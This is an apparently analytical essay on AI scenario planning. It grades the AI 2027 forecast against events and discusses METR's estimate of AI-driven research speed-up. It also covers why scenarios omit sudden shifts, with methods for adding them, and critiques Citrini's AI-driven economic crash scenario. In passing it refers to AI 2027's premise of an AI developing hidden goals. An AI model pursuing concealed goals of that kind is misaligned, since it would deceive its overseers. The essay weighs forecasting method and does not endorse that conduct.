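The 65% depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where events mostly kept pace with the scenario. The team sensibly preferred the category averages, because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

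The score for METR's task lengths depends heavily on which prediction is used. AI was progressing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path to superhuman coding in March 2027 from the same model.

The AI Futures Project graded the story again in August 2026 and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, using about 75% as its main figure. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had been a clear miss.

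The next check changed the assessment much more. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the story's central mechanism five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been below 4%. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

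That estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 for the overall speed-up.

### What came early and what came late

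| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
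| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

Hacking was the clearest case of something arriving early, though this depends on which passage of the story is used for comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and released the model to only about 40 organisations. Johannes Haus, a consultant who runs an independent tracker of the story, counted this as a year early because the model's abilities resembled those of an OpenBrain model from early 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead matched it with a passage in which an earlier OpenBrain model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code, which would make the event a few months late.

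In spring 2026 Haus's tracker covered 53 predictions. Haus rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were still emerging, and 9 could not yet be tested. In Haus's reading, security and political risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. AI agents collect the tracker's evidence and Haus approves each rating, so the totals depend on one person's judgement of what counts as a match.

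FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts for the original project that were more cautious than the project's own. Its review a year later lists many parallels between the story and real events, some of them loose. In the story, for example, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs inside OpenBrain. In reality, the US Defense Secretary labelled the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the move. Both involve a government treating concern about safety as disloyalty, but a planner preparing for the first would not have been ready for the second. The parallels impressed FutureSearch overall, but it moved its median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coding only from 2032 to 2031.

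Predictions about society have been the least accurate. In the August grading, the story's biggest error was about public attention to AI, although the team suspects that it used a poor survey to measure this. AI companies were also less secure than the story predicted. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a December 2026 check by *MIT Technology Review*, which found the story largely right about revenue, power use, data centre spending, coding and hacking. But the predicted 30% rise in the stock market and anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington had not happened. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that forecasts of the models had been good but forecasts of their social and economic effects had been wrong.

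This makes a single ratio misleading for anyone planning outside the AI industry. If a labour ministry stretched every date in the story by a third, it would assume that layoffs and protests were running only slightly late, but they may depend on things the ratio does not measure.

A check against events should also compare the errors in *AI 2027* with those of other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred on the measures its authors graded, but someone who relied on the usual experts would probably have been less prepared than someone who relied on *AI 2027*.

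### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Even if each of a story's ten steps is 85% likely given the one before, the whole path has only about a 20% chance. If one of those steps instead has a 15% chance, the whole path falls to about 3.5%. Lifland recalls giving one such step, the particular goals that the AI develops in the story, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Readers tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail can't make it more likely. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it even among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year, and asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland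 followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it coming about, a habit Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic. "China steals the leading AI model in 2027" may sound far-fetched by itself, but it seems much more plausible after the reader has followed China falling behind and OpenBrain neglecting its security. Part of that change is reasonable, because the story may reveal a cause the reader had overlooked. The rest comes from good writing, and Alexander's job was to make the story gripping.

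Lifland replies that any specific future will contain unlikely details, and that the authors aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. For the main points, such as the timing, the AI's hidden goals and the government's involvement, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. This is a good defence of writing the story, but readers still have to work out which details matter. For example, replacing the biological weapon with another method would not change what a government should do in 2027, but removing the theft of the model would change a great deal, since OpenBrain would then have time to slow down.

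The linguist Emily Bender called the story "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The gradings partly answer this criticism, because they show that much of the story made claims that events could prove wrong, and that some were wrong. Predictions for later dates can't be graded yet, so the gradings don't answer the criticism of those parts.

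### What a grade shows about the untested part

Every grading so far covers only the build-up, because the theft, the take-off, the vote and both endings fall in 2027 or later. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and the team starts its tabletop exercise from that point.

Accurate forecasts of revenue or computing power for 2026 are only weak evidence for the rest of a scenario, because a scenario in which AI levels off in 2028 could have included the same figures. Suppose a planner gives a fast take-off a 20% chance. Strong growth through 2026 might be 90% likely if a take-off is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Seeing that growth should raise the planner's estimate only to about 27% (0.18/(0.18 + 0.48) ≈ 0.27).

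One measurement of whether AI is already speeding up AI research can be more useful than a dozen accurate figures for chips and sales, because the two stories differ on it. If the planner thinks METR's finding is five times as likely if a take-off is coming than if it isn't, the 27% probability rises to about 65%. The factor of five is invented, and the redactions are a good reason to use a smaller one.

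Even that evidence covers only part of the route to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, not the later step to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People who expect that step to take longer often think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which might be slow to collect, so faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. It also doesn't show what goals such an AI would have or how a frightened committee would vote.

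A low score on pace is also weaker evidence against the scenario than it seems. The team keeps the story and moves its dates, so a score of 65% delays the take-off without counting against it. Evidence against the mechanism would be AI writing nearly all of a company's code without making its research much faster. The February and August gradings pointed slightly in that direction, because AI's effect on research speed scored poorly in both, though partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Within three months, METR's report pointed the other way.

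The story may become harder to check. Most of its decisive events happen inside OpenBrain, and *MIT Technology Review* warns that real companies may stop releasing their best models once these are worth more as internal tools than as products. Outsiders could then still check the story's figures for revenue and power use, but not the research speed-up that the rest of the story depends on.

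## Why scenarios leave out sudden shifts, and how to put them in

*The Future Shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) compared 22 scenario studies and found that half contained no discontinuity. Of the 11 that contained one, 10 came from intuitive processes, in which people build scenarios through group discussion and qualitative knowledge, and one came from a formal process with fixed steps and expert or numerical inputs. No study based on a computer model included a discontinuity. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) summarises these results and adds that seven of the 11 were meant to raise awareness, while the other four were meant to show their audience where it could influence the future.

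American security studies showed a similar pattern. In September 1999, a US commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman published a study addendum, *New World Coming*, that examined 20 scenario studies. According to the European Environment Agency, all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely explored anything that could produce startling results. Five followed Shell's method closely and six used variants of it, so the method did not prevent the problem. The commission's main report did warn of a sudden shift, concluding two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

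These samples are small, more than twenty years old and unrelated to AI. The figure of 10 out of 11 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 22 studies used intuitive processes. If 12 did, then 10 of those 12 included a break, compared with 1 of the 10 formal studies, which would be a large difference. If 20 did, then half of each group included a break, and there would be no difference. The finding about computer models is easier to accept because it has an obvious mechanism.

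### Why planners leave breaks out

*Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper about global environmental and social scenarios, gives four causes of continuity bias. The authors base these on their own experience and concede that business and military planners may handle surprises better.

One reason scenarios leave out sudden shifts is the belief that the world changes gradually and that shocks average out. After the 2008 financial crisis, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would not much affect long-term patterns. That is reasonable for temporary disturbances but not for discontinuities, which change the long-term trend.

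Scientific reticence also keeps sudden shifts out of scenarios. Researchers learn to demand strong proof for dramatic claims, and nobody can prove that a break will happen in 2029. A smooth projection needs just as many assumptions, but colleagues are less likely to ask for them. The paper argues that continuity is arguably the least plausible future, but that depends on how many years a scenario covers. If a break has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of a century without one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a smooth path to 2100 is very unlikely. The chance of five years without one is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A smooth scenario for AI in 2030 therefore belongs in the set, alongside scenarios that include breaks.

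The third cause is political acceptability. When a scenario feeds into policy, officials from several governments may have to agree on it. Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, suspect that analysts are pressed to keep their findings acceptable to decision-makers. The main emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and the need for consensus ruled out even imaginative titles. Politics cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Global Discontinuity* reports that the scenarios in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study of the world's ecosystems, also followed smooth paths, even though its non-governmental structure gave its writers more freedom.

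Finally, scenarios leave out sudden shifts because smooth change is much easier to calculate. Suppose a labour ministry fits a model to data from 2010 to 2025 and finds that clerical employment falls by 1% whenever office software becomes 10% cheaper. The model can project a faster or slower decline depending on how quickly the software gets cheaper, but it can't produce a month in which insurers stop employing claims handlers altogether, because nothing like that happened in the data and no equation describes it.

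Organisations also have reason to leave sudden shifts out of their scenarios, because managers may reject a scenario that contains a threat they have no workable response to. The European Environment Agency takes this finding from research on private companies. The people running an exercise may notice this and leave such threats out.

A group that wants to include sudden shifts can still lose them through its choice of method. Postma and Liebl argued in 2005 that standard scenario methods handle predictable factors and known uncertainties well but leave out what nobody can know in advance. Methods built on axes also exclude paradoxical developments, because combinations that look contradictory fail the consistency check. For example, an axis for public trust in AI runs from high to low. If people told pollsters that they distrust AI but relied on it every day for medical advice, a planner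 would have to drop that future or label it as simply high or low trust. Yet that future is a good starting point for a sudden shift, since a single scandal could turn widespread private reliance into a public demand for a ban.

Axes also tend to fix a scenario in one position for the whole period. If one axis runs from slow to fast adoption, a future in which firms adopt AI quickly until 2028 and then stop using it belongs at the fast end before 2028 and the slow end afterwards. Planners need to prepare for that reversal, but the grid can't show it.

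### Three AI scenario sets

To judge a scenario set, a reader can ask whether each break in it has a date, has a cause, and changes later events. If the answers are all no, the set probably describes different end states without explaining how the world reached them. The table shows one of the clearest breaks from each of three published sets.

| Scenario | Break | Date | Cause | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
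| Co-Pilot Economy (World Economic Forum) | The "AI bubble" bursts | Mid-2020s | AI raises productivity less than investors hoped | Funding for frontier AI companies dries up |
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | The best AI systems stop improving | Soon after 2025 | Any of several technical, financial or political limits | AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2025 |
| Decentralised mayhem (Centre for Future Generations) | Outsiders remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model | December 2027 | The developer released the model, trusting safeguards that failed | Automated hacking spreads, and governments ban the release of similar models |

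The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) sorts its scenarios by the pace of AI progress and how well prepared workers are. In The Age of Displacement, the scenario with fast progress and unprepared workers, technology performs more than half of all work tasks by 2030, up from about 22% in 2025. The scenario is compatible with an even rise of five to six percentage points a year, but also with a slow rise to 26% by the end of 2028 followed by a doubling in 2029. A retraining programme that might cope with the even rise would be overwhelmed by the doubling.

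The bursting of the AI bubble is the only break with a rough date, the "mid-2020s", but its timing makes it of little use. The paper appeared in January 2026, so a crash in that period was either already happening or about to start. The crash explains why investors are cautious in the two scenarios with slow progress, but nobody in them has to respond to it as it unfolds.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science similarly groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Each OECD scenario has a passage called "How we get here", which lists alternative causes. Progress might stall because larger models stop improving, because investment falls or because policy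 impedes it. A finance ministry would need to know which cause was responsible, since a fall in investment would reduce tax revenue, while a technical limit might go unnoticed at first.

The accelerating scenario also has no sudden shift. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before, so growth becomes very fast but follows a smooth formula. The paper sets out to describe capabilities, not their effects on society, so it would be unfair to criticise it for leaving out a financial crisis. It also went well beyond what is politically comfortable by including superintelligence as a variant, even though government delegates contributed to it.

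The stalled scenario shows what can go wrong when a set of scenarios gives a sudden shift only one date. Using evidence up to October 2025, the paper assumed that AI would level off at about twice the task length it could handle then, so that in 2030 it could complete four-hour software tasks half the time. By METR's measure, AI had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out. AI could still stall, but at a much higher level, and a department that had planned around four-hour tasks would have to redo its plans.

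The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to passing the test. After the safeguards fail in "Decentralised mayhem", hacking tools spread to people who previously lacked the skill to use them. In 2028 attackers compromise thousands of American servers, and US authorities cause billions of dollars of damage by shutting down the infected systems. The United States, the EU and China then pass matching laws against publishing large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. None of this happens in the scenario's other ending, where the preceding training run disappoints. Readers can therefore trace the later events to a specific cause and argue about whether each step follows. However, the scenario gives only one date for the break, December 2027, and little reason to prefer it to a year earlier or later.

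### The case for expecting gradual change

Leaving out sudden shifts is a mistake only if they are reasonably likely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A better model has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step can only happen so fast. Hospitals and banks move slowly because their mistakes can be serious and regulators oversee their work, and a more capable model doesn't remove either reason. In this view, companies also learn what AI can safely do mainly by using it, which takes time however capable the system is.

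Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that preparing for the wrong future can do harm. A government that expects a sudden catastrophe might restrict powerful AI to a few companies, and the whole economy would then depend on those companies' systems working. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

Figures collected by the World Economic Forum fit this picture fairly well. The share of businesses using AI in at least one function rose from 55% in 2022 to 88% in the latest estimates, but only 23% were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The figures are also consistent with the early part of a sudden shift, because companies that already have contracts, data connections and trained staff can extend their use of AI much faster than companies starting from nothing.

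The argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for work where organisations have to change, such as nursing or claims handling. It is weaker where one actor can cause a large effect without waiting for anybody else. Even if AI spreads slowly through offices, a criminal group can adopt a hacking tool without regulatory approval, and investors can sell shares in an afternoon because they expect jobs to disappear over ten years.

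Sean Lawson (2026), a researcher who has studied cybersecurity policy, criticizes the use of catastrophe scenarios. *The Day After 2* responds to reports that AI companies were rehearsing for a major AI-enabled cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that American cyber policy has followed the same script for about thirty years. Experts describe a disaster as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and say that officials in Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens them into acting sooner. News reports then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, because serious people are worried enough to rehearse it.

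One of Lawson's examples is a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. When Lawson wrote in October 2026, the United States was at war with Iran, and cyberattacks had so far been the least effective part of Iran's response. Lawson accepts that planning for emergencies is worthwhile, but objects to organisations that use frightening stories to win policies that benefit them, and thinks such stories often backfire.

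Thirty years without the predicted disaster is evidence against a high annual risk, but it doesn't rule out a risk of a few percent. If the chance had been 10% a year, the probability of getting through thirty years would have been about 4% (0.9^30), so anyone who claimed odds like that was probably wrong. At 3% a year, it would have been about 40%. The record also mostly predates AI models that can find thousands of unknown software flaws, which may have changed the odds. Because of Lawson's point about motives, planners should find out who wrote a disaster scenario and what policy the writer was asking for before adopting it.

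The two sides expect different things over the next few years, so a planning team can watch for evidence. Gradual change would look more likely if the delay between a new capability and its routine use stayed at several years while models kept improving, if companies continued to have staff approve what AI agents do, or if AI-assisted attacks became more common without causing more damage. A sudden shift would look more likely if that delay shortened with each generation of models, if employers in several industries cut the same kind of job within one quarter, or if a failure at one AI supplier stopped work at many organisations at once.

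Planners can write the scenarios before settling any of this. A set can include one gradual future and several with sudden shifts, and each shift can have a review date after which the team drops it or defends it again. Such reviews would have forced cyber planners to ask every few years why the disaster had not yet happened.

### Starting from events

Planners who want sudden shifts in their scenarios should collect events before choosing the axes. Postma and Liebl recommend building scenarios from particular trends instead of a few driving forces, because planners then exclude fewer combinations as inconsistent. Other methods start with events. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) lists 23 variations on eight types of scenario technique. One of the eight types works with sequences of events, for instance by drawing a tree of what each event could lead to.

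Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process claims and must decide how many human clerks to keep until 2031. Each member of the planning group privately writes down ten events that could happen by then and would change that decision. The lists might include the AI supplier withdrawing its model at a month's notice, a court ruling that automated refusals are unlawful, or claimants using AI to file ten times as many appeals. They should also include good news, such as a new model that clears the whole backlog in a weekend and leaves the office with more staff than it needs. Raskin and Swart likewise criticise official scenarios for leaving out both collapse and rapid improvement in society.

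The group then removes events that would leave the staffing decision unchanged, however dramatic they are. If it runs short of ideas, it can look to minority opinions. A survey of 36 studies of future security, published by the Naval Submarine League, found general agreement on 16 propositions, including that no ideology would rival democracy as Cold War communism had, but almost every proposition had dissenters. The group could similarly list what most reports on AI agree on and take its events from the authors who disagree.

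For each remaining event, the group asks what would have to happen for this unlikely future to come about, a question taken from Postma and Liebl. If nobody can find an answer, the event probably doesn't belong in the set. Most events have two or three possible causes, and the group should choose one for each story, because the cause often determines how much warning there will be.

### Looking for feedback loops and thresholds

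Some breaks never appear on a list of events because no single event causes them. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* calls these hidden discontinuities. They come from slow processes, or from several trends that are each unremarkable but have a large effect together.

To find them, the group can ask what each gradual trend is using up. In the benefits office, AI handles more claims every year and the office does not replace clerks who leave, which uses up its ability to work by hand. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a week and a clerk can process 50 a week by hand. The office would need 200 clerks to keep up if it lost its AI system.

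Delayed claims also lead to phone calls, which take clerks away from processing and so delay more claims. Assume that every 1,000 claims in the backlog keep ten clerks on the phone. If the AI fails when the office has 180 clerks, they process 9,000 claims in the first week and leave a backlog of 1,000. Ten clerks then answer calls, so the office falls a little further behind in the second week. After three weeks the backlog is 4,750 claims, less than half a week's work.

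With 100 clerks, the backlog after one week is 5,000. Half the staff move to the phones, and by the end of the second week the backlog is 12,500. Answering the calls would now take 125 clerks, more than the office employs, so it stops processing claims. The three-week failure that was an inconvenience in the first case is now a collapse, and the only difference is a staffing trend that nobody considered a risk. The planners should put the number of clerks into the scenario and find roughly where the result changes. Real figures would be messier, but even with a spreadsheet this simple, managers would see that the last 80 departures matter much more than the first 20.

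Departments with more elaborate models can do something similar. *Global Discontinuity* recommends system dynamics models, which represent feedback, and agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms reacting to one another. It also suggests treating the periods before and after a break as two stable states that may need different equations. A ministry with an ordinary employment model could run it up to the break, change the relationships that would no longer hold, and continue the run from there. The model still wouldn't predict the break, but its results would no longer contradict the scenario.

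### Inserting wild cards

A wild card is an unlikely event with large consequences that planners add to a finished scenario to see how it would change. Researchers have added a global pandemic and a collapse of the internet to the standard scenarios used in climate research, which otherwise describe gradual change.

A wild card is most informative when planners add the same one to every scenario. Suppose the leading AI supplier shuts down for three weeks in 2029. In the UK's Slow Burn scenario, employers limit what AI can do alone, so most offices would still have people who know the work. They would lose three weeks and then carry on. In Transformation Economy, firms have replaced many of those people. Some firms would never reopen, and the government might require the rest to keep human staff permanently. Comparing the temporary disturbance in Slow Burn with the discontinuity in Transformation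 Economy shows planners that the danger depends on how much firms rely on AI as well as on the shutdown itself.

Wild cards can also restore combinations that the group had deleted as contradictory. The facilitator picks one, such as heavy use of AI together with high public distrust of it, and asks the group to assume that it has happened. If somebody can explain it in a few sentences, the group probably rejected it because of a shared assumption, not a logical contradiction. The European Environment Agency likewise notes that claims of inconsistency are often subjective and may not survive discussion in a larger group.

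Wild cards are easy to misuse, because a group can spend an hour discussing a pandemic without learning anything about its own decision. For each wild card, the group should write down what the organisation would do in the first week, month and year. If all three answers are the same as in the scenario without the wild card, the group should try another one.

### Working back from a failure

A scenario written in chronological order tends to lose its surprises, as Lifland found with *AI 2027*. Planners can avoid this by choosing the surprise first and working backwards from it. In a **pre-mortem**, a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains how. **Backcasting** is broader, because planners can start from any future state, good or bad, and work out the steps that led to it.

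The benefits office might start by supposing that it is March 2030, 60,000 people have gone without money for a month, and the minister has resigned. The group then asks what must have been true just before. It might answer that the AI system had been wrongly refusing claims and too few clerks were available to review them. The office had let its most experienced reviewers leave in 2028 because the error rate looked low. But it had measured errors only on claims that people appealed, and the people with the strongest claims were often too ill to appeal.

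The last step is the most valuable because it describes something the office could check this week, whereas "the AI fails in 2030" gives it nothing to do. A group should therefore keep working backwards until it reaches a fact about the present or a decision someone is about to make. It should also write at least two different routes to the same failure. If both involve losing experienced reviewers, keeping some of them would help in either case.

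Working backwards can make each step seem more natural than it is, because people already know how the story ends. After finishing the chain, the group should read it forwards and ask at every step what else could have happened. For instance, a newspaper might have found the refused claimants in 2029. These alternatives become the scenario's branch points, and at some of them the office could still have prevented the failure.

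### Changing the date of the break

A group that has written a good sudden shift into a scenario usually becomes attached to its date. Shell's planners expected an oil shock in 1975, but it came in 1973. A simple precaution is to run the same shift at an early, a middle and a late date, leaving everything else in the scenario as it would have been at each date.

Suppose a ministry opens a retraining scheme for clerks in January 2028, with 18-month courses. The break is the arrival of AI agents that insurers and banks trust to work alone. If it comes in mid-2027, the scheme doesn't exist yet, and the ministry needs a way to pay people quickly. If it comes at the end of 2028, thousands of clerks are partway through courses for office jobs that are disappearing, so the ministry needs the power to change the courses. If it comes in 2031, the first graduates have been in their new jobs for more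 than a year, and they may lose them before other workers do because they were hired more recently.

The early date tests what is already in place, the middle one tests whether a policy can change while it is running, and the late one tests whether its results last. Readers are also less likely to treat a scenario with three dates as a prediction, which was a persistent problem for *AI 2027*.

### The chance of at least one shock

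Planners often leave every sudden shift out of their scenarios because each one seems too unlikely. The arithmetic shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a department has identified six shocks that would each upset its plans: a crash in AI shares, a long failure at its AI supplier, a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the theft of a leading model, a sudden jump in capabilities and a cut in the supply of chips. Assume for illustration that each has a 5% chance of happening in any year, whether or not any of the others happens.

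The chance that a particular shock happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. But six shocks over five years give 30 opportunities for something to go wrong, so the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The department might have called this future without any break its baseline. The chance of at least one shock is 79%, and the department is slightly more likely to face two or more different shocks (41%) than exactly one (38%).

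Real shocks are rarely independent. A cut in chip supply could bring down AI shares, and a stolen model could lead to a wave of cyberattacks. For example, there might be a one in four chance that the next five years are tense, with each shock 60% likely to happen. Otherwise the years are calm and each shock is 10% likely. Each shock's overall chance is then 22.5%, almost the same as before, but the shocks are more likely to happen together. If they were perfectly correlated, either all six would happen or none would.

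| How the six shocks are related | At least one in five years | Four or more in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 79% | 3% |
| More likely in the same tense years | 60% | 14% |
| All happen or none does | 23% | 23% |

The average number of shocks is about 1.4 in every row, but correlation makes a quiet five years more likely and several shocks in the same period much more likely. If shocks are independent, the department can keep one reserve of money and staff and expect to use it for one problem at a time. It has to check whether its backup plans would fail together if shocks are correlated. For example, a benefits office might plan to cover an AI failure by hiring an outsourcing company, without knowing that the company uses the same AI supplier.

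Some shocks make others less likely. A crash in AI shares, for example, could delay a jump in capabilities by cutting off its funding. This kind of correlation can raise the chance of at least one shock above 79%, while making it rarer for several to happen at once. Planners can account for links between shocks without precise figures by asking, for each pair, whether the first would make the second more likely, less likely or neither. They can then write at least one scenario around the group of shocks with the most links.

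The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on how many shocks are listed. With 20 independent shocks instead of six, the chance of at least one in five years would be above 99%, so anyone can make disaster look almost certain by adding items. A shock should count only if it would change the decision at hand, and two descriptions of the same event should count once. If the department could carry on much as before after a crash in AI shares, it should take the crash off the list, which would lower the chance of at least one shock from 79% to 72%.

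## Constructing a scenario of sudden economic disruption

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI succeeds and the American economy collapses. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published the essay on Sunday 22 February 2026, with the investor Alap Shah as co-author. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Share prices fell the day after publication, and several economists attacked the essay that week. Unlike most published AI scenarios, it gives dates, causes and consequences for its disruptions, so readers can test each step separately.

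### From office layoffs to doubtful mortgages

The chain begins with software. By late 2025, a competent developer using AI agents can copy the main functions of many commercial products in weeks, and customers use that threat to negotiate discounts. Software companies that charge per user also lose revenue when their clients cut jobs, since a client that dismisses 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI. Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for consumers hurt businesses that relied on customers' inertia, such as insurers, delivery apps and card companies.

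The first layoffs raise profits and share prices, but then spending weakens. Citrini attributes about three-quarters of discretionary spending to office workers, who make up half of US employment, and estimates that a 2% fall in their employment cuts such spending by 3–4%. Savings hide the effect for two or three quarters. Many displaced workers take worse jobs, pushing down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.

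Companies usually invest less in a recession, but in the essay they buy more AI because it replaces staff who cost more. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Weak sales give it a reason to automate again, and Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

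Debt then speeds up the loop. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, has financed many software companies on the assumption that their customers will keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer service company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan. The fund managers had said they could wait out such losses, but much of their money comes from life insurers they own, and so from households' retirement savings. Regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and the crash comes in November 2027.

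In the Citrini Research memo, house prices have fallen 11% in San Francisco by June 2028 and more borrowers are paying late, but the $13 trillion mortgage market has not collapsed. The memo presents a collapse as a possible next step, which could bring the fall in share prices to about 57%.

### Whether lost wages mean lost demand

A dollar that a company saves in wages stays in the economy. If the company cuts its prices, customers have more to spend on other things. If it keeps the dollar as profit, somebody can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. This is the central argument of *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Frank Flight's (2026) reply to Citrini for the trading firm Citadel Securities. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Flight argued that Citrini's result requires wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none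 of their gains.

Other economists agreed. Albrecht objected in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the essay stops after the first step and leaves out what happens when the dismissed staff's work becomes much cheaper. Tyler Cowen went further in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), arguing that even implausibly fast progress would create new products that people want to spend money on.

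This objection concerns the mechanism, so moving Citrini's dates back would not answer it. It is especially damaging to what the essay calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. GDP counts goods and services that somebody buys or adds to stocks. The memo describes a recession in which real GDP shrinks, yet it also states of 2028 that "the output is still there", without reconciling the two.

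The objection is weaker for the first year or two. Suppose $100 billion moves from wages to profits in a year. The workers would have spent $90 billion of it. If the owners spend $40 billion and their companies invest another $30 billion, total demand falls by $20 billion until prices come down or investment rises. A scenario writer should put numbers on these flows, which Citrini did not. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* relays a similar complaint from the economics blogger Noah Smith that, without an explicit model, readers can't see which assumptions produce the spiral.

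*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one link in the scenario, in which companies keep automating even though layoffs reduce their industry's sales. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and the AI that replaces them costs $30. The employer saves $70, minus the cost of integrating the AI into its work, which rises with each further task. The displaced worker recovers 30% of their income elsewhere and would have spent half of the lost $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal companies share those sales, the one that automated loses only $3.50. It therefore keeps automating until integrating the next task costs $66.50, although the ten companies' combined profit would be highest if each stopped at $35.

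So competing companies can automate more than is good for their own profits, even when they all see the result coming. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which is close to the assumption Flight rejects, but the researchers report that the problem remains when they relax their assumption. Their model does not support the spiral, though, because each company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so falling demand never pushes anyone to automate further.

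Citrini's defenders also cite "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialisation in which British output per person grew while wages stagnated. It shows that workers can miss out on the gains from technology for a long time. But the British economy grew throughout, so the episode is better evidence for prolonged wage stagnation than for a crash.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman also rejects the demand argument, with one exception. If the losers from AI had heavy debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of this, but the second half of the essay is an attempt to describe it and deserves more attention than it received.

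A crisis on the scale Citrini describes probably depends on mortgage losses, a link the memo leaves unfinished. In the essay, software makes up 7–13% of the assets of the big private credit managers. As a rough calculation, if 13% of all $2.5 trillion in private credit were in software and lenders lost half of it, they would lose about $160 billion. If a tenth of the $13 trillion in mortgages defaulted and lenders lost 40% on each, they would lose $520 billion. The life insurers could make the private credit loss more dangerous than its size suggests.

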